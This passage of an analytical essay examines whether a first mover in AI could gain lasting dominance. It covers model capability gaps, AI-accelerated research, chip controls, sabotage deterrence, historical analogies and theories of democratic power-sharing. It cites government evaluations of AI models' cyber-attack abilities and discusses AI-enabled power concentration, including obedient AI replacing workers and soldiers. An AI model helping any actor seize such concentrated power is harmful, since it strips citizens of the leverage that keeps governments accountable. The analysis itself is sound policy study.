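AISI's results show how this can happen. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 matched models from February on the short tasks. But in April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

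Followers sometimes do better than expected. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key tests. Not all of those tests measured cyber capabilities, so Amodei may still have been right.

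### Whether AI research has begun to speed itself up

The doubling time could fall sharply if AI took over AI research. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, it has found no sustained twofold speedup in its progress. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

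The two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly, and the other 74 percent took as long as before. Research would then go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace, and 90 percent to make it ten times as fast. The speedup therefore stays small until Claude does most of the work, and grows quickly as its share nears 100 percent, unless AI can't do the remaining tasks.

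Epoch AI's index provides an outside check on whether AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. Since September 2024, the frontier on the index has risen in a nearly straight line, whereas it should be rising faster each year if that speedup were growing. This evidence isn't conclusive. A point on the index may represent a larger improvement at the top of the scale than at the bottom, and companies have been spending much more on computing power, so the steady rise doesn't show how much AI contributed. The index also leaves out models that only their developers have used.

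In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the benefit from AI-assisted research was perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected this to change within a few years. The benefit would then favour companies with the most computing power, because they can run more copies of the best AI on their own research. The gap between companies could widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

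This effect raises RAND's λx, while copying lowers it. The log gap stays constant when the lag and the rate of progress are both steady, as has roughly been the case for Chinese and American models since late 2024. That would put the present close to the border between RAND's convergent and divergent cases, so a moderate change in research or copying could decide whether the gap grows or shrinks.

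### Closing the channels

The American government has tried hardest to control hardware, using export controls to limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that Chinese models are only six and a half months behind American ones, which seems surprisingly close.

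A large lead in chips gives a much smaller lead in time, because each improvement in AI takes several times more computing power than the last. If the computing power needed for a frontier model rose fourfold every year, a follower with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power would be two years behind if nothing else helped it. American companies' lead is also reduced because they use many of their chips to serve customers and several of them repeat one another's experiments.

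The other reason is copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without copying. It says Chinese developers learn which methods work without paying for the failures, train on American models' outputs, and buy similar training material later at a lower price. If the estimate is right, stopping all of this copying would increase the leader's advantage from about 5 times to about 25 times, assuming a doubling time of three months.

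The United States can close some of the loopholes in its chip controls. Chinese developers have rented advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. After the United States tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases, and data centres in the region had idle chips, which suggests that the rented chips had mattered. The restrictions also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese chipmakers may catch up.

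Companies can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers now hide much of the reasoning a model produces before its answer. That reasoning is some of the most useful material for training another model. Developers can't hide the answers themselves, because paying customers have to receive them.

A company that keeps its best model for its own use, as Stix and colleagues expect some to do, avoids this problem. Outsiders can then compare only the public models. If a company held back each model for six months, its actual lead would be six months longer than its public models suggested. Its competitors might be holding back models too, so outsiders wouldn't know which company was ahead.

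ChinaTalk argues that if American companies spent an extra six months safety-testing their models before release, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the American lead might survive. For the same reason, it says the United States could slow its AI development without losing its lead, although material limits on research would use up part of that lead.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead they should be. None had a clear answer. A number of months can't really settle the question, because a seven-month lead is modest if AI capability doubles every year but enormous if it doubles every month.

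### Slow adoption

Models can spread between developers in months, but useful work with AI takes years to spread through an economy because companies have to train staff, connect the AI to old computer systems and reorganise work around it. Earlier technologies also took years to spread through the economy, and many economists expect AI to do the same. CFR cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which 27 percent weren't using AI and only 7 percent were using it significantly. It also cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

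If AI spreads this slowly, a lead of a few months has little economic value. If a country gets a model seven months before its rivals but takes ten years to put it to use, those rivals will have equally good models for more than nine of those years. The countries that gain most may not be the ones that build the best models. The United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, according to Microsoft figures reported by CFR.

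Cheap models help followers compete. Each attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far. A firm may not need the more capable model for routine office work.

The evidence for slow adoption comes from AI that helps with parts of a job. Companies would have to reorganise less for an AI that could do the whole job, because they could hire it much as they hire a person. And a leader that uses AI mainly for its own research, or in factories it builds from scratch, doesn't have to wait for other companies to change. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's leads will turn into dominance, but a weaker reason to doubt that a lead in AGI would.

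Slow adoption by rivals can also preserve a lead. Sytsma argues in his summary for RAND that rivals may catch up in models without catching up in deployment or infrastructure. A country with half the data centres can have an equally good model but run only half as many copies of it. This doesn't necessarily favour the United States. Sytsma notes that China has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, and according to CFR, China generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

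### Stopping the leader

Rivals who can't catch up may try to slow the leader down. The mildest way is to withhold something the leader needs. Nvidia designs chips that China wants but depends on minerals that China largely controls, and the US and Chinese governments have both used export controls as leverage. A country that supplies a part the leader can't get elsewhere could bargain for access to the leader's AI, at least until the leader finds another supplier.

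*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would go further and try to stop a state from building superintelligence. A state that controlled a superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger them too. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project, and could sabotage it by means ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on its data centres. Because each state knows this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

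*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. It argues that the arrangement already describes relations between the leading AI powers, though governments would have to work to keep it stable. It recommends clear warnings about which actions would provoke which responses, more openness about what happens in data centres, and building them far from cities.

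A short lead makes sabotage easier, because a saboteur only has to delay the leader's project until others catch up, not destroy it. If the follower is seven months behind, a seven-month delay is enough. AI projects also depend on large buildings full of expensive equipment, which are hard to hide or replace quickly.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear attack is obvious, but there is no agreed point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. A rival that acts too early may start a war by attacking what is only a commercial project, while one that waits for certainty may find that the leader has already finished or that the leader's AI can now defend against an attack. Secret internal models make the timing even harder to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing setting thresholds and watching rival projects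 among the tasks that have no clean technical solution.

States also hesitate to attack preventively, even when they see a great danger. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. An AI power with nuclear weapons would be a much more dangerous target than China was then.

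Fear of sabotage could also make the leader behave worse. It might hide its research, spread it over many sites, try to finish before anyone noticed, or use its own AI to disrupt its rivals first. The leader would then have less time for safety testing, which is part of what Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect.

Deterrence is weakest when a country becomes dominant through gradual economic growth. Rivals might have a clear reason to act against a secret project to build a superweapon, but they would not have one against a country whose share of world output rose by a few percentage points each year because of better factories and more data centres. They would also be buying that country's products as it grew.

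## Historical comparisons

Britain became the first industrial economy while selling cloth, iron and machinery to countries that later overtook it. Writers on AI use its history, and that of the United States after 1945, to judge how much power a country can gain from a technological lead. Other cases are more directly relevant to the claim about constitutional institutions, including the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and medieval Venice, where the richest families closed the parliament to everyone else.

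### Britain's industrial lead

Davidson's estimate that the United States could produce more than half of world output relies on the eightfold rise in Britain's share between 1500 and 1900. His Forethought essay attributes that rise to the industrial revolution, which historians usually date from about 1760 to 1840.

The usual source for such long comparisons is the economist Angus Maddison. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, gives these percentages of world output:

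| Year | Britain | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| 1700 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| 1870 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 1913 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 1950 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 1973 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 2001 | 3.2 | 21.4 | 12.3 | 5.4 |

Britain's share of world output rose eightfold from 1500 to 1870, but only threefold from 1700 and by about 70 percent from 1820. The choice of period matters for Davidson's argument. If the American economy started at 25 percent of world output and grew relative to the rest of the world as Britain's did from 1500 to 1870, its share would reach about 74 percent. It would reach about 53 percent, just over the threshold of half, if it matched Britain's growth from 1700, and only 38 percent if it matched the growth from 1820.

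The starting figure of about 25 percent is also high for this comparison, because it measures the American share of world output at market exchange rates, while Maddison adjusts for price differences between countries. With that kind of adjustment, the American share today is about 15 percent, and an eightfold rise in output relative to the rest of the world would take it to just under 60 percent. Most of the historical eightfold rise happened before 1820, and Maddison warns that his figures for that period involve more conjecture.

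Population growth accounts for part of the rise in Britain's share of world output. Britain had 0.9 percent of the world's people in 1500 and 2.5 percent in 1870, so its output per head rose only about threefold relative to the world average. This doesn't weaken Davidson's argument, because in his scenario robots would enlarge the workforce much faster than births enlarged Britain's. A more serious problem is that Britain never came close to producing half of world output. Even in 1870, China and India each produced more than Britain.

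Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843, but the technology still spread. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorized the design of the machinery and sailed to America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had helped build a working mill in Rhode Island.

Britain adopted free trade in 1846. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), this helped it reach the highest output per head of any country except Australia by 1870. But American manufacturing was already more productive than British manufacturing by the middle of the century, according to research by Stephen Broadberry that Maddison cites. Between 1870 and 1913 American output grew by 3.9 percent a year and British output by 1.9 percent.

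*British Economic Growth and Development*, a survey from Oxford University's economics department, says the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly because their workers left farms and their services improved, and less because of any change in how their factories compared with Britain's. It adds that other countries were bound to grow faster than Britain while they caught up, and that Britain could later borrow technology from them.

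The comparison with AI is weakest on the speed and source of growth. British output grew by about 2 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, doubling every 34 years. Crafts (2014) writes that the economy's growth potential was still limited, partly because education and science were primitive. A country whose AI designed better AI would have a self-reinforcing technology, which Britain's steam engines were not, and the people copying it might not have decades to learn.

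Output figures also don't show how much political control Britain gained abroad. In the comments under the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo responded to Davidson's example of the German robot factory. He pointed out that European colonisers had built many factories, mines and railways in Africa, America and India, often through peaceful trade, and had still ended up in control. Davidson replied that a host government could tax the factories, but he called the analogy "chilling". A host can tax a foreign company only while it governs itself, and Britain ruled most of India while India's economy was larger than Britain's.

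Inside Britain, political power spread during the same period. In 1832, after riots in several cities, Parliament gave the vote to more of the middle class and gave seats to industrial towns such as Manchester, which had had none. The Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate in England and Wales, to about two million, and the act of 1884 extended the vote to many rural workers. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men.

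Britain became more democratic while it led the world economically, and industrial growth probably helped. It created rich manufacturers who resented the landowners' control of Parliament, and it gathered workers into cities, where they could organise. Unlike British industry, however, a first mover with AGI would not need workers. The right to vote for Parliament was also extended only within Britain and Ireland, so people in India, whom Parliament governed from 1858, had no vote.

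### The United States after 1945

The American lead after the Second World War was larger. In 1950 the United States produced 27.3 percent of world output, slightly more than all of Western Europe and nearly three times as much as the Soviet Union. George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, wrote in 1948 that the United States had about half of the world's wealth. His figure was rough and referred to wealth rather than annual output, but Americans at the time had good reason to think their position was extraordinary.

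Over the next 23 years American output grew by a factor of 2.4, but the American share of world output fell to 22.1 percent. The United States grew 3.9 percent a year, while Western Europe grew 4.8 percent and Japan 9.3 percent. Davidson cites this kind of catch-up growth, in Japan and later in China, as a reason to doubt that a leader could outgrow everyone else. He also notes that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

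The American government helped its competitors catch up. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, opened its market to European and Japanese goods, and let its companies license technology abroad. It wanted prosperous allies against the Soviet Union more than it wanted a larger share of world output. A first mover in AI might make the same choice for the same reason, but then it would not be making the large effort to prevent diffusion that Davidson thinks necessary. The relative decline of the United States nearly stopped after 1973, and the country still led in 2001, with 21.4 percent of world output.

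The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom treats this as a possible decisive advantage that the country did not use, though some people wanted it to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

The American nuclear monopoly was probably not a decisive advantage. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in 1948, and slow bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory. The Soviet army was in the middle of Germany. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies responded mainly by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

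The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953. The test took place in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

Writing in Mint in 2026, Kaushik Basu, a Cornell University economist and former adviser to the Indian government, notes that the only time anyone used atomic bombs in war was when the United States alone had them. He argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries acquired the bomb, and he thinks the same logic may apply to AI. In his view, the United States should seek an agreement with China, and even without one it has no reason to race ahead at full speed.

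Basu's observation is correct, but it rests on two bombs dropped in three days at the end of a world war. The United States used none in the other four years of its monopoly, although nobody could have retaliated in kind. It also used none against North Korea or China in the Korean War (1950–1953), when neither had nuclear weapons. Fear of the Soviet Union may explain the restraint in Korea, but so may moral reluctance, the small stockpile, and doubts about whether the bomb would help. The case suggests only that a monopolist's restraint depends on its own judgement, and that a rival's weapons give it another reason for restraint.

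Aschenbrenner draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that American leadership made it possible to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. However, the United States and the Soviet Union together drafted the main treaty limiting that spread, which dates from 1968, when five countries had the bomb.

Neither Britain nor the United States turned its lead into permanent domination, and the reasons are similar. Each had far less than half of world output, so other countries could trade and invest without it. Their discoveries reached competitors through emigrants, exports, licences or spies, and copying was quicker than discovery. Both governments also thought they gained more from rich trading partners than from weak ones.

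The first two reasons depend on the pace of growth. In 1949 a delay of four years did the Soviet Union little harm, because the American stockpile grew slowly at first. If an automated economy doubled every year, the leader would grow sixteenfold in four years, before its rival had started. The third reason may also weaken, because a leader that could make everything at home would have less need for customers.

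### The Gulf War

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology means in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The US-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, and the Iraqis had had time to dig in, so the attackers would normally have needed three to five times as many soldiers. The coalition still destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war.

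| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | more than 3,000 |

Aschenbrenner points out that the coalition won the 1991 Gulf War with understandable technology: guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time.

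The 1991 Gulf War shows that a military lead of a few decades can decide a war between forces of equal size. It also shows why a follower can't always close such a gap by buying weapons. Iraq had bought modern tanks from the Soviet Union and fighter jets from France, but it couldn't buy the satellites, trained crews and communications that made the coalition's weapons work together.

But the coalition also had advantages other than technology. The ground war followed 38 days of bombing, which had cut the Iraqi army's supplies and destroyed many of its tanks. Iraqi troops were poorly trained, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not come to its defence. The coalition's members also had economies many times larger than Iraq's. None of this would hold for a war between the United States and China.

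The claim that a leader could make decades of military progress in months needs separate support. To gain 20 to 30 years of progress in one to three years, a leader would have to advance 7 to 30 times as fast as usual, in production as well as research. The American stealth bomber that flew over Baghdad had entered service in 1983. A leader that had the designs but not yet the factories would have a much smaller advantage on the battlefield. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this problem, so his military argument depends on the same rapid industrial growth as Davidson's economic one.

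Winning a battle doesn't give the winner control of a country. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after losing the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 an American-led force took Baghdad in three weeks, but American troops then spent more than eight years trying to establish a stable government. Occupations usually fail for lack of soldiers, police and officials who know the country and will obey orders. The most worrying difference between Iraq and a future case is that obedient AI systems could in principle fill those roles.

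### The East India Company

The East India Company acquired powers of government on a scale that no modern company has matched. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with fortified warehouses. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers.

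The East India Company gained control of India without first outgrowing its economy. By Maddison's estimates, India produced more than eight times as much as Britain in 1700, and the company was only a small part of the British economy. It won by exploiting divisions among Indian rulers, borrowing from Indian bankers and recruiting Indian soldiers, then using the taxes of each conquered province to pay for further wars. Davidson's threshold of half of world output is therefore a condition for outgrowing others peacefully. A well-organised company can gain political control from a much smaller base if it can use other people's resources against them.

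Parliament began to take control of the East India Company when the company ran out of money. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the cost of the company's armies rose, and in 1772 the company asked the British government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and let ministers see the company's correspondence. In 1784 Parliament placed the company's political decisions under a board of ministers. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India.

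The company resisted throughout. Its directors and returning officials had the money to buy seats in Parliament, and in 1783 they helped defeat a stronger bill that would have placed the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. George III used the defeat to dismiss the government that had proposed the bill.

As part of the same rescue, the Tea Act of 1773 helped the company sell its surplus tea in the American colonies, and colonists in Boston threw a shipment into the harbour. In *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, an essay on this tradition of opposition to monopoly, Teachout (2026) argues that Americans must apply the premises of their democracy to the economy if they are to be free.

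The East India Company's history is somewhat reassuring about AI companies. Even with its own army and tax revenue, the company could not defy the British state, because it needed the state's loans, navy and periodic charter renewals. But the state was slow to act, passing its first serious regulation eight years after the company gained tax powers and taking another 85 years to end its role in government. Orders from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so officials in India often acted first and explained later. An AI company that moved much faster than its regulators would create a similar delay without the distance, and one with plentiful income might never need a government loan.

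The people of Bengal passed from one foreign ruler to another. Parliament protected British institutions from the East India Company's wealth and brought the company's officials under British law, but it gave Indians no say in choosing either ruler.

### The trusts of the Gilded Age

In the United States during the Gilded Age, between about 1870 and 1914, large combinations of companies known as trusts came to dominate oil, sugar, steel and other industries. Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus professor of economics at Stanford University, thinks that technology companies have produced a second Gilded Age. He argues that technology-based monopoly power threatens democracy, according to a summary by Texas Public Radio (2026) of his books, which include *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026).

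In El HuffPost's *Un economista de Stanford, sobre las tecnológicas, la concentración de poder*, a Stanford economist compares the leaders of technology companies with John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie. He argues that the industrialists used a version of Darwin's theory to present themselves as a natural elite that ought to direct society, and he sees similar ideas in Silicon Valley. He describes a mostly legal and gradual threat, in which companies lobby for favourable laws, fund the campaigns of friendly politicians and help to defeat hostile ones.

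Kurz thinks that today's technology companies are harder to remove than the trusts were. In an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Monopólio das big techs coloca democracia em risco, alerta pesquisador* (2026), he says that President Theodore Roosevelt could fight the trusts in court because they were illegal, whereas technology companies build their power within the law and keep it. Their scale, low costs and data discourage others from competing directly, and nearly every successful start-up now plans from the beginning to sell itself to a larger company.

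The contrast is overstated. Rockefeller organised the Standard Oil trust in 1882, eight years before the Sherman Act made such arrangements a federal offence. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply the act to a purchase that gave one company control of nearly all American sugar refining. Roosevelt did not win his first major case, against a railway combination, until 1904, and the Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, after he had left office. The Sherman Act still applies, though Kurz is right that it does not reach a monopoly won by faster research, which is the case that matters most here.

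Competition also weakened the trusts. Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of American oil at its height but only about two-thirds by 1911, after prospectors found large new fields in Texas and other companies grew up around them. Defenders of free markets add that Standard Oil's low costs made kerosene much cheaper for households. That is a good reply to complaints about the company's prices, but not to complaints about its political influence. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to William McKinley's campaign in 1896, then a very large sum. State legislatures also still chose U.S. senators, and companies could bribe a legislature more easily than a whole electorate.

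Kurz estimates that monopoly power produced $25.1 trillion of capital gains on American stock markets between 1980 and 2017, more than half the value of all traded shares in 2017. The estimate doesn't measure how much influence shareholders bought with those gains. In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman warns that giving so much power to the companies with the largest data centres could bring back the corrupt politics of the Gilded Age.

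Those politics did not last, which matters most for the comparison. Congress banned corporate donations to federal campaigns in 1907. In 1913 the states ratified constitutional amendments that allowed a federal income tax and let voters elect senators directly. The reformers drew support from farmers, small businesses, trade unions and newspapers that the trusts did not own. In the same decades, Southern states took the vote away from most black citizens, for reasons that had little to do with the trusts, so the period was not a general advance for democracy.

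The trusts differed from a first mover in two ways that made reform easier. There were several of them, with competing interests, so a railway might oppose an oil company that demanded lower freight charges. They also employed large numbers of people, who could strike. A single company whose AI systems did most of the economy's work would face neither check.

### Medieval Venice

Wealth from long-distance trade first made Venice's government more open and later made it more closed. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler (2014) follow the city from about 800 to 1600, using records of thousands of council members, contracts and marriages. They argue that trade changed who was wealthy, and that the wealthy then changed the rules of government.

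Venice's trade with Constantinople and the eastern Mediterranean grew quickly in the second half of the tenth century and made many merchants rich. The number of prominent citizens who endorsed the decrees of the doge, the city's ruler, grew from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982, which is one sign of the merchants' rise. In 1032 the merchants ended de facto hereditary succession to the doge's office. In 1172 they established a parliament, the Great Council, which monitored the doge and restricted most of what he did.

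A new kind of contract, the colleganza, let poorer people take part in overseas trade. An investor who stayed at home put up the money, and a merchant with no capital of his own made the voyage and typically kept a quarter of the profit. If he turned 100 ducats of goods into 200, he earned 25, which he could invest in the next voyage. Some families rose this way, others lost their fortunes at sea, and a small group became extremely rich.

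Puga and Trefler traced the 8,178 seats that members won in Venice's Great Council between 1261 and 1296, and found that the richest families were losing seats to newcomers. Between 1297 and 1323, these families made membership hereditary, a change Venetians called the Serrata, or closure.

Trade was still making new families rich, and they could have led a revolt against the closure. In Puga and Trefler's model, the established families prevent this by admitting the newcomers to the council, and the enlarged group then bars everyone else from both politics and the best trade. The records fit this sequence. By the early 1330s, nobles had shut poorer families out of the most profitable voyages. They later stopped using the colleganza and financed the state's galley convoys through relatives and marriages with other rich families. Most of the families that dominated this trade after the closure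 had dominated the council before it.

Venice kept its constitutional forms until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. The Great Council continued to meet, and the doge never regained his old freedom of action. The nobles had come to use the limits on the doge to protect their own power, and a secret service established in 1310 helped them keep it.

An older tradition among historians holds that the nobles governed in the interest of the whole city and that the Serrata changed little. Puga and Trefler reject this view. Their evidence on seats and contracts is strong, but they set aside the rivalry between clans, which other scholars consider central to Venetian politics. Their findings also come from only one city. They cite research on the Atlantic trade which found that merchants gained power over the king only where the monarchy was already weak, so new wealth may strengthen whatever the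 existing institutions are.

Venice is still the closest of these cases to the danger of an AI elite gradually shutting others out. Cheap access to AI could at first let many people start businesses, as the colleganza let poor merchants trade, and the owners of the best systems could later restrict access to themselves and those whose support they needed. The comparison fails on scale and dependence. The Venetian nobility consisted of many families that watched one another, and it still needed sailors, shipbuilders and foreign customers. A company with AGI might need fewer allies, and so have less reason to admit newcomers at first.

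### Dominance between states and institutions within them

Britain's industrial lead, American power after 1945 and the Gulf War concern dominance between states, so they bear mainly on the economic claim and on how much a lead helps in war. The Gilded Age trusts and Venice concern institutions within a state. The East India Company belongs in both groups because it ruled in India while the British Parliament regulated it.

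None of these cases tests the whole argument, because no country has outgrown the rest of the world and then rewritten its constitution. Economic dominance and the loss of political rights also occurred separately. Britain extended the vote while it was the leading industrial power, and Venice closed its council while Genoa was still a serious competitor for its trade. Political rights depended less on a country's lead over others than on who received the income at home. British employers needed millions of workers, who could strike or riot, while in Venice a few hundred families controlled the most profitable trade.

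## Why democratic constitutions depend on dispersed economic power

Several theories of constitutions hold that rulers share power mainly because they need other people, as Britain needed factory workers in the nineteenth century and soldiers in the First World War. If those theories are right, a first mover in AI could endanger democracy without staging a coup or breaking a law, because it could manage without most citizens' work or military service.

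The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers share power with people whose taxes, work and military service they need.
2. Advanced AI could supply the revenue, the work and the soldiers.
3. A first mover would own that supply.
4. The first mover, or a government allied with it, would therefore have less reason to share power.

The argument concludes only that a government would have less reason to share power, and the government might still go on sharing it. The first premise also has to be true of the present. Kings once called parliaments because they needed money, but that history is a reason for concern only if the need for money, workers and soldiers still helps to keep parliaments in place today.

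### Three theories of the bargain

The economist Yoram Barzel and the sociologist Edgar Kiser traced voting in medieval England and France to taxation. A king could take money by force, but force is expensive, and people who expect confiscation hide their wealth or produce less of it. To fund a large undertaking such as a war, he did better to ask taxpayers for their approval. The vote assured them that they would pay only for projects they thought worthwhile, and the king collected more. Because both sides gained, the king had reason to hold votes even without the threat of a revolt.

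North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, ask what stops a ruler from breaking the bargain once he has the money. In 1617, for example, James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the interest at the end of the year but refused to return the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 for it.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented the country's wealth holders, so the people who lent to the government could now veto a default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders had come to trust the state.

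They stress that the settlement was self-enforcing because each side had reason to keep to it. Parliament had just removed a king and could do so again. It also gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, so he gained more by keeping the bargain than he could have by breaking it. Historians dispute how much changed in 1688, since interest rates did not fall at once and property was already fairly secure.

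Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but the exceptions matter more for AI. North and Weingast note that several rulers defaulted once they found a second, larger source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. In the 1630s Charles I came close to living on customs duties without calling a Parliament. Income from AI could also be a second source of money.

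Neither theory explains why rulers gave the vote to people with little property. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites did so to prevent revolution. The rich could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had no reason to expect the payments to continue once the danger had passed, whereas the vote would let them keep demanding money.

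Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of five, and that a revolution would gain them 50 a year on average. The rich can pay them at most 100 in that year and will pay nothing in the other four. That averages 20 a year, so the poor do better by revolting. If the poor have the vote and use it to win 60 every year, they do better by not revolting, and the rich would rather lose 60 a year than lose everything they own.

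Acemoglu and Robinson add in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that a revolution is a more serious threat when people have little to lose from it, for example in a recession. Their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, extends the idea into a general theory that democracy is a concession to a credible threat of revolt.

The European record gives this theory fairly good support. *Workers of the World, Unite!* tests it on the years from 1820 to 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government felt. It finds strong support for the theory and some evidence that wars also led to reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of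 Germany, but it also cites large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. Competition between parties mattered too. In 1867 the British Conservatives passed a wider reform than the Liberals had proposed the year before, partly to outdo them.

Military service can spread power in a similar way. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare bronze weapons with iron ones. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power became less centralised. Robot soldiers would resemble bronze weapons, because only the owners of advanced factories could field them. Such an army might have let Charles I defeat his opponents, since North and Weingast think they would probably have failed if he had had a standing army.

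| Theory | Why the ruler gives way | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Barzel | Taxpayers pay more readily for spending they have approved | AI income could replace their taxes |
| North and Weingast | Wealth holders can refuse money and remove the ruler | A state that owned AI would need no loans; if companies owned it, they would become the wealth holders |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | The poor can revolt | Strikes would stop less production, and automated forces could suppress a revolt |

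Barzel, North and Weingast describe bargains among people with property, so their theories explain limited government better than they explain democracy. If companies own the AI, they are in the position of the landowners and merchants of 1688, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to let them approve its plans. But a state that owns the AI itself may not need anyone's approval. The threat of revolt is the only one of these mechanisms that protects people without property, and AI could weaken it more than the others.

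Partly weakening the threat of revolt might have the opposite effect, however. If the poor in the example could threaten a revolution every other year, payments of 100 in those years would average 50 a year, which might satisfy them without the vote. The vote matters most when the threat is serious but rare. AI that made revolts rarer without making them hopeless could therefore leave an elite with good reason to keep holding elections. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the first proposition of their 2000 paper, so the exact conditions are less settled than the general idea.

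### Carvalho on the end of mutual dependence

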